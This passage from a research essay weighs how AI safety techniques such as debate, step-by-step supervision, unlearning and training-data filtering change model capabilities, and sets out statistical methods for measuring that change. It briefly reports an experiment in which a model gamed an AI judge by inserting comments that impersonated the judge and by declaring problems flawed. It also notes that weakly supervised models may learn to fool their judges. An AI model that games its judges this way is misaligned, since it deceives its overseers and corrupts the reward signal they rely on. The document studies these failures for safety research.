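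Uesato and colleagues explain the underlying worry with a hypothetical assistant rewarded for its users' overall satisfaction. It might learn to steer people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead judge each action on its merits, later changes in their preferences don't increase the reward for that action, so training gives the assistant no incentive to cause those changes.

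This is a reasonable argument, but the 2023 experiments don't test it. Lightman and colleagues measured how often the system reached the right answer, and they didn't reward any model for well-reasoned steps. In the notation of the first section, they report a clearly positive ΔC but only argue for a positive ΔS. The trace errors in the 2022 study come closer to a safety measurement, although Uesato and colleagues caution that a model's written reasoning need not match the computation that produces its answer. Correct written steps are still useful to a student, but they're weaker evidence about a model that might deceive people.

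Ren and colleagues are right that step-by-step supervision improves capabilities, though "repackaged" is a little unfair to a paper whose abstract leads with the maths results. The correlations they cite are a poor guide to which oversight methods improve capabilities. GPQA and QuALITY are test sets for debate, and the debate experiments left every model as capable as before. Neither of the two studies of step feedback used these test sets. Judging scalable oversight as a whole hides this difference between debate and step-by-step supervision.

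A theoretical result complicates both arguments for step feedback. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that, under standard assumptions about the training data, learning from final answers is statistically no harder than learning from steps, "up to polynomial factors" in the number of steps. It suggests that any gap between the two in experiments probably comes from the algorithms. If so, better algorithms could erase the capability advantage of step feedback, and companies would lose a commercial reason to use it. But a polynomial factor can be large. If it were the square of the number of steps, learning from final answers could take up to 400 times as much data for 20-step solutions, which would be more than enough to account for the gap that Lightman and colleagues measured.

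### Training with debate

Debate has zero capability effect only if nobody trains on the result, and its inventors meant it for training. Kenton and colleagues stress that their experiments use already trained models and that the full test is to train debaters on the judge's verdicts. They hope this training would improve both the judge's accuracy and the debaters' skill at the task. Better skill at the task is a positive ΔC, so a successful debate method would increase capabilities by design.

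The same reasoning applies to any form of oversight that works. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that if a weaker system can judge a stronger one accurately, its feedback could make the stronger one better. Ren and colleagues also argue, without relying on correlations, that crowdworkers' labels will eventually be too poor to improve the best models, so developers will need better supervision to keep making progress. I think this is their strongest argument for treating scalable oversight as capabilities research. The work can still be useful for safety, because a developer who trains a strong model on poor labels may get one that is good at fooling its judges.

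Some developers already use debate to improve capabilities. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that developers use debate and self-play mainly to generate synthetic data for improving weaker models. It also warns that debaters may become so much more capable than the judge that training reinforces sophisticated errors.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests debate as a source of rewards. One model proposed an answer to a coding or logic problem and another criticised it. This improved the judge's labels only when the critic was better at recognising correct answers than the judge was alone. Most of the gain came from the critic's opening verdict, and further rebuttals made no difference. The experiments measured the quality of the labels as a training signal, so they do not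 show how capable a model trained on them would become.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) compares models trained with and without a debate opponent. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model supplies the rewards instead of people. Without an opponent, one player wrote solutions and a language model judged them. As training went on, this player's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. It had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, to write in an authoritative tone and to declare problems flawed. With an opponent to challenge the solutions, accuracy reached its peak more slowly and then stayed there.

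The debate-trained model is behind early in training but ahead late in training, so the capability effect of debate in this experiment depends on when one measures it. The model is behind at first partly because the researchers used a learning rate four times lower to keep the two players stable and only half of each batch trained the solutions. The experiment compares accuracy on the task, so it doesn't settle the effect on general capabilities.

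A developer with an answer key could stop ordinary training at its peak accuracy and lose much less. But scalable oversight is meant for problems without an answer key, where the developer would see only rising rewards and have no signal to stop. The fairer baseline for debate is then the model that ordinary training produces after its accuracy has declined. Debate training makes the model more capable than that baseline because it prevents the model from learning to fool its judge.

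## Removing hazardous knowledge: when the metric falls with scale

A developer who removes hazardous knowledge wants the model to get worse at answering questions that could help a person build a weapon or attack a computer system. Developers usually measure success with WMDP, a test on which knowing less earns a higher safety score. Across the chat models in the 2024 study, that score had a correlation with capability of −0.875 for biology, −0.811 for chemistry and −0.860 for cybersecurity. But researchers have cut accuracy on the biology questions by more than half while lowering general benchmark scores by only a few points, so a large gain in safety on this measure doesn't require a large loss of general capability.

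### A knowledge test with its sign reversed

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the test, which has 4,157 four-option questions: 1,520 on biology, 2,225 on cybersecurity and 412 on chemistry. Academics and consultants wrote questions about knowledge close to dangerous information and left out anything experts considered sensitive. A model that scores low probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, but one that scores high may still be unable to put the facts together.

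If A is a model's accuracy in per cent, its safety score is

S = 100 − A

Inverting a score reverses the ranking of the models, which changes only the sign of the correlation. So a correlation of −0.875 for safety on the biology questions is a correlation of 0.875 for accuracy, about the same as for QuALITY, a test of reading long texts. Ren and colleagues left out their usual arguments for and against working on this area because they considered the negative correlation obvious.

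WMDP accuracy rises with scale because larger models learn more from their training text, some of which bears on weapons. The correlation therefore reflects differences in general knowledge between models, whereas a removal technique changes what one model knows about one topic.

### Unlearning after training

Unlearning changes a finished model's parameters so that it loses particular knowledge. Li and colleagues published a method for this along with the test, called CUT (contrastive unlearn tuning). It fine-tunes the model to minimise

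‖M(x) − (M₀(x) + c·h)‖² + λ‖M(y) − M₀(y)‖²

averaged over many texts. M(x) stands for the activations at one layer of the model during fine-tuning, and M₀(x) for those of the original model on the same text. The x texts are hazardous and the y texts come from Wikipedia. The vector h is the difference between the model's activations when a prompt describes it as a novice at a topic and when the prompt describes it as an expert, and c and λ are constants.

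The first term pushes the activations on hazardous text towards those of a novice. The second keeps the activations on ordinary text where they were. This resembles activation steering, except that it changes the parameters and is meant to affect only certain subjects.

The team applied CUT to the biology and cybersecurity knowledge of two open chat models, with 7 and 34 billion parameters. The control is each model before unlearning. Except on MT-Bench, scores are percentages, and guessing would give 25%.

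| Test | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 65.5 → 29.3 | 76.3 → 30.9 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 42.9 → 24.9 | 45.8 → 29.2 |
| WMDP chemistry (not targeted) | 44.2 → 40.5 | 54.4 → 50.2 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.5 → 57.0 | 72.9 → 69.0 |
| MMLU college biology | 65.3 → 64.6 | 88.2 → 81.9 |
| MMLU virology | 52.4 → 22.9 | 56.6 → 27.7 |
| MMLU college computer science | 50.0 → 47.0 | 67.0 → 52.0 |
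| MMLU computer security | 63.0 → 50.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 |
| MT-Bench | 7.33 → 7.20 | 7.65 → 7.11 |

These figures allow a rough check of whether the trend line shows how much capability a model must lose to become safer. Before unlearning, Yi scored 14.4 points higher than Zephyr on MMLU and 10.8 points higher on WMDP biology, or about 0.75 points of WMDP biology for each point of MMLU. At that rate, Zephyr's loss of 1.5 points on MMLU should have lowered its WMDP biology score by about 1.1 points, but the score fell by 36.2. In the notation of the first section, α is −0.75, αΔC is 1.1 and the other 35.1 points are Δu, the part of the safety gain that capability doesn't explain. Along the trend line, a 36-point drop on WMDP biology would have required Zephyr to lose about 48 points on MMLU, leaving it far below the score expected from guessing.

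Two models make a crude trend line, but the slope would have to be about thirty times steeper to explain Zephyr's result.

Chemistry works as an informal second control. Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn it because they weren't sure the benefits would outweigh the drawbacks, and the chemistry score fell by only about four points in each model. So most of the effect was limited to the targeted subjects.

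The models may also have forgotten only the material the test covered, not the whole topic. For biology, the hazardous texts included the papers the team had used to write the questions. Li and colleagues therefore tested the models on 122 more questions, which they had judged too sensitive to publish. Both models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, before and after unlearning. That is reassuring, though the private questions were written by the same process.

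### Damage to neighbouring subjects

The worst damage barely shows in the overall MMLU score. Virology is one of 57 subjects, so if all subjects count equally, Zephyr's 29.5-point fall in virology lowers the overall score by only about 0.5. After unlearning, Zephyr did no better than guessing on an ordinary virology exam. The spillover was wider in Yi, the larger model, which lost 38 points in computer security, 15 in college computer science and 6.3 in college biology. Only Zephyr's college biology score stayed almost unchanged.

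Li and colleagues blame the Wikipedia text in the second term, which doesn't help the method distinguish hazardous virology from textbook virology. They had collected harmless biology papers and ordinary programming material for this purpose, but CUT worked better with text unlike the hazardous material, because similar text tended to restore the knowledge CUT had just removed.

The team also measured spillover with nothing hazardous involved, by unlearning whole school subjects from Zephyr and testing a neighbouring one.

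| Subject unlearned | Its own score | Neighbouring subject | Neighbour's score | All of MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 38.8 → 22.2 | Mathematics | 34.6 → 33.5 | 58.6 → 56.6 |
| Economics | 60.2 → 29.0 | Econometrics | 45.6 → 36.8 | 58.6 → 56.1 |
| Law | 56.7 → 22.9 | Jurisprudence | 71.3 → 32.4 | 58.6 → 50.8 |

Spillover from one subject to another depends on how much they share. Jurisprudence lost more points than law itself, while mathematics barely changed, although its score started so close to guessing that it could not fall much. Overlap also seems to distinguish the two hazardous fields. Li and colleagues think that some offensive biological knowledge, such as the history of weapons programmes, can be removed without much loss to medicine or defence, whereas most cybersecurity knowledge is useful to both attackers and defenders. They suggest giving vetted professionals access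 to the original model.

Some unlearning techniques do reduce general capability along with hazardous knowledge. SSD, an older method, lowered Zephyr's hazardous biology score by 10.3 points and its MMLU score by 17. Another, LLMU, lowered them by 6 and 13.3 points, and the model's MT-Bench score fell from 7.33 to 1.00. Both methods were applied to the same model as CUT and faced the same correlation, so the difference in results came from the techniques.

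The LLMU result also shows a weakness in WMDP as a safety metric. A model that answers at random gets 25%, which is about the best safety score a developer could want, so the easiest way to improve the score is to ruin the model. This differs from TruthfulQA, where scaling a model up can improve its score. A paper that reported only the fall in WMDP accuracy would therefore be uninformative, whatever the correlation across models.

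### Leaving the material out of the training data

A developer can instead keep hazardous text out of the training data, which means training a new model. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for biology in *Deep Ignorance*, training 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each.

They flagged any document that contained at least two keywords from a list. Their strong filter removed every flagged document, which was 8.42% of the main training text and 9.36% of the text for a shorter final stage. Their weak filter did the same to the main text, but in the final stage a small classifier checked the flagged documents and removed only 4.96% of the text. They replaced the removed documents with flagged ones that had passed the classifier, so that the model still saw a similar amount of science.

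The control, a model of the same design trained on the same number of unfiltered tokens, scored about 50% on the standard version of WMDP biology. The filtered models did no better than guessing when they had to judge each answer separately, without seeing the other options. On multiple-choice questions they did worse than the control, as intended, but their scores dropped less than those of models treated with circuit breaking, a later relative of CUT that disrupts a model's processing of harmful text.

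The difference between the two formats may come from how people wrote the options. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the WMDP biology questions right. They dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. Clues in the options could let an otherwise competent model that knows nothing about the subject score well above 25% on the full test. CUT's scores of about 30% on that test suggest that it removes facts and probably also disrupts the model's ordinary test-taking whenever the subject comes up, which is a loss of general skill on a narrow range of inputs.

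To measure general capabilities, the team used the 53 MMLU subjects that don't overlap with the filtered material, along with HellaSwag and two other tests of common sense and reading. They report only minor effects and no apparent net loss in abilities outside biology. They tested high-school and college biology separately because a developer would want to keep that knowledge. The claim of no net loss doesn't cover these subjects, where one would expect most of the damage. The team also warns that discarding so much text may affect a model in ways that standard benchmarks miss.

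The *Deep Ignorance* filter may have removed a lot of harmless text along with the hazardous text, though the amount is hard to know. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) puts the filter's precision at 44%, which would mean that more than half of the discarded documents were harmless. O'Brien and colleagues regard better classifiers as a tractable engineering problem.

One more experiment suggests that filtering removed facts but left general skills, such as reading and reasoning about biology, in place. When the prompt included the abstract of a relevant paper, the filtered models answered questions about it well. For a developer worried about misuse, this ability is also a weakness, since a search tool can supply the missing facts.

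At Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered text and one on unfiltered text. A classifier gave every document a score for harmfulness, and the team discarded those above a threshold. At the threshold they highlight, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with an uncertainty of 0.4 points on each figure. They describe this as a reduction of 33%, measured from guessing:

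(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 0.33

By the same measure, CUT removed about 89% of Zephyr's hazardous biology score. The models and questions differ, so the comparison is loose, but filtering clearly left most of the Anthropic model's limited hazardous knowledge in place.

Chen and colleagues found no significant drop on MMLU as a whole, on its chemistry and biology questions, or on code, prose or mathematics, though the mathematics results were noisy. When they made the filter stricter, chemistry and biology scores fell first. Because the starting score was only 8.7 points above guessing, the experiment can't show how much a highly knowledgeable model would lose.

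A classifier's score in preliminary tests can also be a poor guide to how useful it is as a filter. The team tested several kinds of classifier on synthetic documents written by a language model. When they added the one with the highest score as a second check on real training text, it didn't help, and WMDP accuracy even rose slightly.

### What the control should be

Removing text changes both which text the model reads and how much. One way to separate these effects is to train a control model on data from which the same amount of text has been removed at random. Neither filtering study uses such a control as its main comparison, but this matters less than it might seem.

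Chen and colleagues built the filtered dataset from a larger pool so that both models in a pair trained on the same number of examples. Removing random documents and replacing them from that pool would only have produced another ordinary sample of it, like the one used for the unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues replaced the removed tokens by repeating a small part of the remaining text. A random-removal control would show whether that repetition had any effect, though the effect is unlikely to be large because less than a tenth of the text was removed.

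Replacing the removed data with more training on the remaining text can even make a filtered model better at other subjects. Shilov and colleagues trained small models on English Wikipedia, some without the biology articles, and gave each the same number of training steps. The filtered models were better than the unfiltered one at predicting text on culture, geography and history, because they had spent more of their training on those subjects. If the filtered models had trained for fewer steps instead, they might have done worse than the unfiltered one. When ΔC is small, its sign can therefore depend on what replaces the removed data.

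Outsiders can't make any of these comparisons for commercial models. OpenAI has said it filtered harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, from the training data of an open-weights model, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that the large companies have the resources for such work but disclose very little about it. Without a published score for an otherwise identical unfiltered model, nobody outside the company can calculate ΔC.

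### Confining knowledge to removable parameters

Filters miss some hazardous documents, and the model learns from them. A newer approach lets the model learn from everything but steers the hazardous knowledge into a small set of parameters that the developer later deletes. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) proposed the general method. For each training example, the training algorithm computes a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the adjustment to each parameter. Gradient routing blocks some of these adjustments, depending on the example.

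Shilov and colleagues refined this into selective gradient masking. They set aside one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units in each layer of a model with 254 million parameters. Training then treated three kinds of document differently:

- Documents labelled as biology could change only the reserved parameters.
- Some of the documents labelled as other subjects ran with the reserved parameters switched off, so the rest of the model learned to work without them.
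- All remaining documents trained the whole model as usual, including any biology that the labels had missed.

After training, the team set the reserved parameters to zero. They used ordinary biology as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge and compared the resulting model with one trained on unfiltered data and two trained on filtered data. The weak filter removed only biology articles, and the strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and earth science.

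| Model | Biology removed | General subjects, against the unfiltered model | Medicine, chemistry and earth science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | Least | Slightly better | Worse than the unfiltered model |
| Strict filter | More | Slightly better | Worst |
| Gradient masking | Most | Slightly worse | Between the two filters |

Gradient masking caused a small loss of capability on general subjects, equivalent to losing about 5% of the training compute. It kept more knowledge of the neighbouring subjects than the strict filter did, and it removed more biology knowledge than either filter.

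A model that is worse at everything will also be worse at biology, so Shilov and colleagues compared the models at equal levels of general skill. They saved versions of each model throughout training and plotted each version's error on biology against its error on other subjects. Within an ordinary training run, both errors fall together, much as WMDP accuracy and MMLU accuracy rise together across finished models. At any given error on other subjects, the model trained with gradient masking had a higher error on biology than the filtered models, so it had lost knowledge of biology in particular.

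A simpler experiment helped explain why this method copes with missing labels. The team trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish, then removed the Spanish. They deliberately left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, under 1% of the unlabelled amount. Once the labelled examples had taught the reserved parameters some Spanish, the unlabelled Spanish text mostly changed those same parameters. The leakage shrank as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. If that trend continued, removal would become easier with scale even as the WMDP scores of untreated models get worse. But these models are tiny, and Shilov and colleagues didn't use WMDP because models this small would score too poorly for the results to mean anything.

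A single training run produces two models, one with the reserved parameters and one without, which a developer could offer to different users. Comparing these two models would not measure ΔC correctly, because the capability loss from gradient masking occurs during training and affects both. Measuring that loss requires comparison with a separately trained ordinary model.

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) extends the idea to mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. The method adjusts an existing model, keeping its shared parameters frozen. Hazardous text changes only the router and a designated set of experts. General text trains the other experts with the designated ones switched off, so any hazardous knowledge already in the other experts should decay. Training on general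 text could raise or lower capabilities by itself, so the right baseline is the original model with the same extra training on that text.

Knowledge that a model never learned, or learned only in parameters that the developer then deleted, has generally proved harder to restore by further training than knowledge suppressed by unlearning.

Narrow removal seems to work for facts because they come from a small share of the training documents. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it doesn't work for tendencies such as toxicity or compliance with harmful requests, which don't require precise knowledge. They cite two studies in which filtering out toxic or harmful text sometimes made models easier to trick after safety training. The finding that a developer can change u without changing C much therefore applies to specialist knowledge, and a team that wants to filter out a behaviour would have to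 measure the effects on u and C for that behaviour.

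## How to test a technique for a capability effect

Several of the studies above leave a technique's capability effect uncertain because of how the researchers set up the comparison. Some researchers published no capability scores for the modified models, some trained the two versions with different settings, and in preference training the measured effect depended on the baseline. A team can avoid most of these problems by deciding how to make the comparison before training.

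### The versions to compare

To test a technique T that involves further training, such as preference training on harmful requests, the team starts from one saved model M and makes several versions of it.

| Version | Treatment | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| M | None | Starting point |
| Placebo (M+P) | The same amount of further training, on neutral data | Measures the effect of further training by itself |
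| Ordinary use (M+T) | The technique, with the settings that work best for safety | Measures the capability effect of the technique as intended |
| Tuned use (M+T′) | The technique, with the settings that raise capabilities most | Estimates what someone who wanted capabilities could get from it |
| Positive control | A change already known to raise capabilities slightly | Checks that the tests can detect a gain that small |

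The placebo plays the same part as a pill without the drug in a medical trial. Its data should match the safety data in length, format and source, but have nothing to do with safety. For refusal training, that could mean ordinary requests with ordinary answers. The capability effect then splits into two parts:

ΔC = [C(M+T) − C(M+P)] + [C(M+P) − C(M)]

Suppose M scores 60.0 on a capability test, the placebo version scores 60.8 and the version with the technique scores 61.0. ΔC is 1.0, but 0.8 of that comes from training the model for longer, which any developer could do. If the version with the technique scored 60.0 instead, it would be 0.8 points worse than a model given the same training on ordinary data, but a comparison with M alone would show no effect.

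Techniques that don't involve further training need other placebos. For activation steering, Li and colleagues pushed the activations in a random direction. For data filtering, a team can remove the same amount of text at random.

The baseline also has to use the same amount of compute as the technique, including compute used after training. If a system picks the best of 100 attempts, the baseline should get 100 attempts too. Lightman and colleagues matched attempts in this way when they compared their verifiers with a majority vote.

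Tuning effort is harder to match. Researchers long thought that SGD, a simple training algorithm, was inherently worse for language models than Adam, the usual one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) cites later work that found only a very small gap once SGD had the right settings. A team that spends weeks tuning its own technique but runs the baseline with default settings can accidentally produce a similarly misleading gap. A reasonable rule is to try the same number of settings for every version.

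### A wide set of capability tests

*Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment close to this design, though it studied capabilities rather than safety. It tested 19 published changes to the transformer architecture. Every version trained on the same text in the same order, and its compute per training step was within 0.13% of the baseline's. The models had 1.2 billion parameters, and the main score was an average over twelve benchmarks.

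Measuring only text prediction can miss most of the damage a change does to a model's capabilities. One change replaced softmax, the function that sets how much weight the model gives each earlier token, with a simpler function. The resulting model was only 2.4% worse than the baseline at predicting held-out text, but its average benchmark score was 16 points lower.

An average can also hide a large loss in one subject. Unlearning removed Zephyr's knowledge of virology but barely changed its overall MMLU score. The team should therefore report each test as well as the average, and include subjects close to the one the technique targets. It should choose the tests before seeing any results. It also has to decide which tests count as capability tests, because studies classify them differently. For example, TruthfulQA is a safety metric in the 2024 study but one of Zhao and colleagues' twelve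 capability benchmarks.

### Uncertainty from the questions

A benchmark contains only some of the questions that its designers could have asked, so part of any score is luck. Suppose the capability test is the full MMLU, with 14,042 questions, and a model gets 70% right. The standard error, the typical size of the error from this luck, is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 14,042) = 0.39 points

If we treat two such scores as independent, the standard error of their difference is √2 times that of one score, or 0.55 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 1.1 points, on each side of the measured difference.

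But M and M+T answer the same questions, and they usually agree on most of them. Suppose that exactly one of them is right on 6% of the questions, which is about 843. The other 94% contribute nothing to the difference. If the two models are equally good, each should win about half of the 843, and chance will typically move the margin between them by √843, or 29 questions. The standard error of the difference is therefore

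√(0.06 / 14,042) = 0.21 points

and the interval shrinks to about 0.4 points either way. Pairing the answers question by question costs nothing except keeping the individual answers. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls it a "free" reduction, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that controlled experiments can detect differences several times smaller this way.

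The 0.4 points are the margin of error around a measured difference. A real gain has to be larger than that to be detected reliably, because chance can make the measured gain smaller than the real one. By Miller's formula, the team has an 80% chance of finding a gain significant if the real gain is about 2.8 standard errors, or 0.6 points here. If the real gain is 0.4 points, the chance is only about one half.

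The standard error can be larger when a benchmark asks many questions about the same passage, because a model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions but only 588 passages, and when Miller accounted for this, the standard error was three times larger. A model that reasons at length before answering may also answer the same question differently each time. In Miller's invented example with 198 questions, asking each question ten times instead of once lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

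### Uncertainty from the training run

The test should also account for randomness in training. Two runs of the same recipe produce slightly different models if they use different seeds, the numbers that set random choices such as the order of the data. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) likens repeating a run to measuring one object twice to learn how precise a ruler is before claiming that two objects differ in length. In its experiments, the variation between training runs was roughly twice the variation from sampling. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) recommends that a new recipe's gain exceed the differences between runs of the old one.

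Zhao and colleagues trained their baseline three times and got average scores of 48.20, 48.15 and 48.53, a standard deviation of about 0.2 points. Single benchmarks can vary more. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), three copies of a model shared the first 90% of their training and saw different data in the last 10%. Their scores had a standard deviation of 0.1 points on MMLU and on the average of ten tests, but 0.9 on a test of everyday knowledge. Fully separate runs would probably differ more, since they wouldn't share any training.

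If the MMLU score in the example also varies by 0.2 points between runs, a comparison of one run per version has an uncertainty of about 0.7 points instead of 0.4. With three runs per version, the uncertainty falls to roughly 0.5.

Testing many techniques also produces false alarms, because about one in twenty useless changes will seem to have an effect at the usual 5% significance threshold. Six of Zhao and colleagues' 19 changes seemed to improve the average score. Two improvements, of 0.9 and 0.7 points, remained after they divided the threshold by 19 to allow for the number of tests. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) had already found that many published changes brought no gain in a common setup. A capability gain reported in the paper that introduces a technique is therefore weak evidence by itself.

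### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "no effect"

Safety papers often report that a technique caused no significant change in capabilities. Suppose the measured change is +0.3 points, with an uncertainty of 0.4 either way. The interval runs from a loss of 0.1 to a gain of 0.7, so the change isn't significant. This result rules out a large effect but not a small one.

A team that hopes to find no capability effect benefits from using a small test, because a small test is more likely to miss a real effect. If a model gets half the questions right on a 164-question benchmark, the standard error of its score is about 4 points, so a real gain of several points will usually not be statistically significant.

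An equivalence test removes this advantage. Before running the experiment, the team chooses a margin, say half a point, and claims there is no important effect only if the whole interval is within it. The interval from −0.1 to +0.7 fails with a margin of half a point and passes with a margin of one point. With 164 questions, passing at either margin would be almost impossible. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a method of this kind, first developed to measure how ways of speeding up a model affect its answers. The method uses equivalence margins fixed in advance, paired comparisons, a null test on two samples from the same model, a condition known to have no effect, and positive controls.

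### A capability check on 1,601 safety techniques

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), the largest recent comparison of safety techniques, used a much looser check. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 invented training methods to reduce ten problems, including deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks. They tried 1,601 methods, most on open models with two to seven billion parameters. They used each method to train a model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and an automatic evaluator scored the result on three to five safety benchmarks.

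The evaluator tested capabilities with 300 questions from MMLU, 200 problems from GSM8K and 200 prompts from IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. It rejected a method if the trained model's 95% interval on any of the three lay entirely below the untrained model's interval. With 200 questions and a score of 70%, each interval extends about 6 points either way, so the score must fall by nearly 13 points before the two stop overlapping. Chen and colleagues put the threshold at roughly 11 to 13 points and state that the check can rule out a collapse in capabilities but not a smaller change.

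They also report that, with the best method for each problem, MMLU stayed flat or rose in eight of ten cases. GSM8K stayed flat or rose in seven, and fell by 10 points with the method against reward hacking. IFEval fell in all ten, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

Every IFEval loss passed the check, and together they are still good evidence of a real loss. If the methods had no effect on IFEval, each score would be about as likely to rise as to fall, and ten independent scores would all fall about once in a thousand times. The ten results are not fully independent, because the team used only five starting models and the same 200 prompts throughout, but even five independent scores would all fall only about once in 32 times.

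Comparing the trained and untrained models prompt by prompt would probably have shown whether the losses were real, without any extra prompts. If the two models' results differed on 20% of the 200 IFEval prompts, the uncertainty in the score difference would be about 6 points, and the five largest losses would all be significant.

The check also catches only losses in capability, so a method that raised MMLU by 15 points would pass. It therefore limits the alignment tax but not capability externalities. That was a sensible choice for a team that wanted to make models safer without making them much less capable. But the experiment had no placebo, so nobody can tell whether the higher MMLU scores in some cases came from chance, half an hour of further training or something specific to the methods. Chen and colleagues add that the methods may have harmed abilities outside maths, college-level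 knowledge and instruction following.

### Converting points into compute

Whether an effect of one point is large depends on the test. Near the top of a benchmark, a point can represent a great deal of progress, and in the middle much less. The compute-equivalent gain expresses the effect in training compute, which is comparable across tests. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* defines it in four steps, given here with F for training compute:

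1. Train a model without the technique, using compute F, and measure its performance p.
2. Measure the performance p* that the same compute gives with the technique.
3. Estimate the compute F′ that a model without the technique would need to reach p*.
4. The compute-equivalent gain is F′/F.

Both models should use the best split of compute between parameters and training text, since otherwise part of the gain could come from the baseline's poor split.

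The estimate of F′ requires models of several sizes trained without the technique. If they show that each doubling of compute adds g points to the test, then

compute-equivalent gain = 2^(ΔC/g)

Suppose g is 2. A technique that adds one point is worth 2^0.5, or 1.41, times the compute. The 0.4 points of uncertainty in the paired MMLU comparison correspond to a factor of 2^0.2, or about 1.15. So even if the measured difference is zero, the technique could still be worth about 15% more compute. In the unpaired comparison, which has 1.1 points of uncertainty, it could be worth about 46% more.

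A gain of 1.15 is small, but ten techniques with that gain would together equal about a fourfold increase in compute if their gains multiplied. The same measure can express a loss in capability. The models that Shilov and colleagues trained with gradient masking performed like ordinary models trained with about 5% less compute, a compute-equivalent gain of about 0.95.

Training records sometimes allow an estimate without new experiments. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) bases one of its estimates for the transformer on translation between English and French. The best earlier system took 7.7 × 10¹⁹ operations to train, about 23 times as many as the 3.3 × 10¹⁸ needed for a transformer that did at least as well.

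A technique's measured capability effect depends heavily on the test. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* collects published results and estimates that InstructGPT's training gave a gain equivalent to more than 3,900 times the compute for following instructions, more than 130 times on some language benchmarks and no gain on many others. It also estimates that a verifier trained on solution steps has an advantage over one trained on final answers equivalent to about 8 times the compute on a maths benchmark. The system with the step-trained verifier isn't generally equivalent to one trained with 8 times the compute, because more pretraining tends to help with nearly everything. To measure a general capability effect, the team has to calculate the gain on its whole set of tests.

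### Testing at several sizes

A compute-equivalent gain can also change with the amount of compute. Gundlach and colleagues measured these gains for known capability advances. They changed one component of a small transformer at a time, such as the training algorithm or the way the model encodes token order, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same error on held-out text. Most changes gave less than a twofold gain. Together, the tested advances gave a 7.9-fold gain over an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7, so gains can overlap when a developer combines advances.

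Most of these gains stayed about the same as models grew, but the gain from replacing the LSTM with the transformer increased. It was equivalent to about 8 times the compute at a lenient error threshold, 29 times at a stricter one that takes more compute to reach, and about 77 times at 2017 compute levels. Gundlach and colleagues estimate 352 times at 2023 compute levels, but they get this figure by extending a fitted curve far beyond their experiments, whose transformers had at most 29 million parameters. They also acknowledge that better settings for the LSTM might narrow the gap.

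Sanderson and colleagues found a stronger version of this pattern in small GPT-style models of two sizes. Together, the advances they classed as independent of compute gave gains equivalent to up to 3.5 times the compute. The advances they classed as dependent on compute made the smaller models worse and only matched the baseline as size increased. Testing only the smaller models would have led to the conclusion that these advances reduce capabilities.

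Safety techniques can behave the same way, as the change of sign in Anthropic's early RLHF experiments suggests. Testing at three or more sizes addresses this by showing the trend in the gain as well as its value at each size. Suppose a technique's compute-equivalent gain is 0.90 for a model trained with 10²⁰ operations, 1.10 at 10²¹ and 1.35 at 10²². At two MMLU points per doubling of compute, the scores change by −0.3, +0.3 and +0.9 points, so a paired MMLU comparison would find no significant difference at the two smaller sizes. But the gain grows by a factor of about 1.22 with every tenfold increase in compute. If this trend continued, the gain would reach 2.5 at 10²⁵ operations.

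Such an extrapolation is risky because, with only three sizes, noise in the smallest model's result can create or hide a trend. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, all the versions that finished training at 3 billion parameters had effects in the same direction as at 1.2 billion, but the changes that had helped ranked in a quite different order at the larger size. One of the two improvements that had passed the strict threshold failed to train at 3 billion parameters with any of three seeds.

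The compute needed for the full design depends on whether the technique applies during fine-tuning or pretraining. Five versions, three seeds and three sizes make 45 runs. Fine-tuning methods like those of Chen and colleagues take half an hour per run on one chip, so all 45 would take less than a day. Pretraining Zhao and colleagues' 1.2-billion-parameter models took about 16 hours on one eight-chip machine, and their 3-billion-parameter models took about three days on two. Few safety teams could run every combination for a technique that changes pretraining, and it would be sensible to drop the tuned version and the positive control at the largest size before dropping the placebo.

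### Tuning the technique for capabilities

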